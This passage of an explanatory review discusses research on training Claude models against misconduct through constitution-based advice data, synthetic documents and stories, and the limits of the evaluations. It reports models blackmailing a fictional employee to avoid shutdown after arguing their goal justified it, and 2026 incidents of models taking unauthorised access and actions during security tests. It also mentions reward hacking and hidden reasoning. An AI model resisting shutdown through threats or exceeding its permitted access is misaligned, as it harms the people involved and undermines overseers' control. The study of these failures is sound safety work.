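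The misconduct rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave and why. After the assistant drafted its advice, another instance of Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out a different step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised the rate only to 2%.

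Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But a rewrite can change the recommendation and the tone as well as the reasons, so the rewriting result supports a broader claim, that small differences in a good example can matter a great deal. Knowing what the rewritten replies had in common would help other developers decide what to imitate.

The trained model's reasoning suggests that it can both avoid blackmail and explain what is wrong with it. Before this training, models that blackmailed Kyle often wrote that the situation was a gray area and then argued that their assigned goal justified the threat. In a printed example from after the training, the model lists blackmail as one of five options, calls it manipulative and accepts the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. The study did not measure how often the model could explain what was wrong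 with conduct in other situations.

### Documents without bad examples

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. A collection of more than 300 million tokens, including a few stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, with more emphasis on stories of good AI, reduced it from 65% to 19%. These models had otherwise received only a little general chat training, so their starting rate was much higher than in the experiments with Sonnet 4.

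The instructions for these documents prohibit misaligned examples. Any quotation from Claude or another real AI must fit the constitution, because a model that reads about AI behaving badly "could learn that this is how they behave". The instructions still allow documents to criticise the constitution, and Anthropic wanted some of them to do so.

Anthropic's rule is stricter than the approach of Tice and colleagues, whose good documents often describe the bad option and why the AI rejected it. Anthropic did not test whether the rule helped. Users in the advice conversations often consider breaking a rule, which suggests that a good example can safely include a bad proposal, but in those conversations a person rather than the AI proposes the misconduct.

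Adding about 12,000 stories to the other training documents reduced Claude's rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories were not about blackmail or situations like the tests. The narration described the AI character's thoughts and feelings, such as when it set a boundary or handled criticism calmly. The researchers are unsure whether these details mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

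Several things could explain why fiction helped here and not in the other study. The Claude models were more capable, and Anthropic's stories described in more detail how a character reached a decision. Tice and colleagues also suspect that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be unable to apply the lesson of a quiet story to a dangerous situation. No one has directly tested any of these explanations.

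### When several changes happen at once

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original misconduct tests, and that the company used these methods on every production model from then on. But between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the company also improved other training data, the reinforcement learning tasks and the way it scored them. The result therefore shows that the combined changes worked on those tests, but not how much the constitution, the stories or the advice contributed.

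The smaller experiments are more informative because they change fewer things. In one, the researchers added descriptions of software tools the model did not need, along with more varied system prompts, to chat-based safety exercises, but kept the users' requests the same. Misconduct on the dilemma tests then fell faster during training, although the exercises contained no new moral reasons. Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, while the dilemmas involved acting through tools, so part of the original problem was probably that the model had learned its norms in the wrong setting.

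Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning would erase the effect of the documents. The researchers gave several versions of a smaller Claude model the same harmlessness training. The versions that had read about the constitution kept their advantage, and the advantage was larger in versions also trained on good chat examples, so the two treatments can work together. But because the reinforcement learning was itself meant to make models harmless, the experiment is weaker evidence about training that rewards bad conduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in that case.

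Repeated use of the same tests also inflates the final score. The researchers tried many datasets and kept those that worked on the dilemmas, which favours methods that happen to suit those dilemmas. The separate audit partly guards against this. Later models may also have been trained on descriptions of the blackmail test, since Anthropic had published it. Anthropic pretrained Sonnet 4 before publishing the test, so the experiments with that model avoid this problem and are better evidence about the method than Opus 4.5's perfect score.

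### How far the lessons spread

Some of Anthropic's measurements suggest that a model can attach a norm to a particular character. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5. A model might know the constitution's norms well as facts about Claude without applying them whenever it acts.

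Seven months after the favourable results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models. The warning doesn't contradict the result with the advice data, where the effect of training did carry over from conversations to actions, but it makes that result look more like a success in a difficult area than a general rule about teaching with reasons.

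Incidents in the summer of 2026 support the warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took unauthorised actions online during security tests. The testers had deliberately turned off the safeguards against hacking, and in three of the cases a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task and to motivated reasoning (finding arguments for what one already wants to do).

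Motivated reasoning is a problem for a method that teaches through reasons. The models that blackmailed Kyle had discussed the ethics of doing so beforehand. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a model could learn to produce the right explanation while something else determines what it does. Developers who train on reasons therefore have to test how the model behaves in situations unlike the training examples, and cannot rely on how good its explanations sound.
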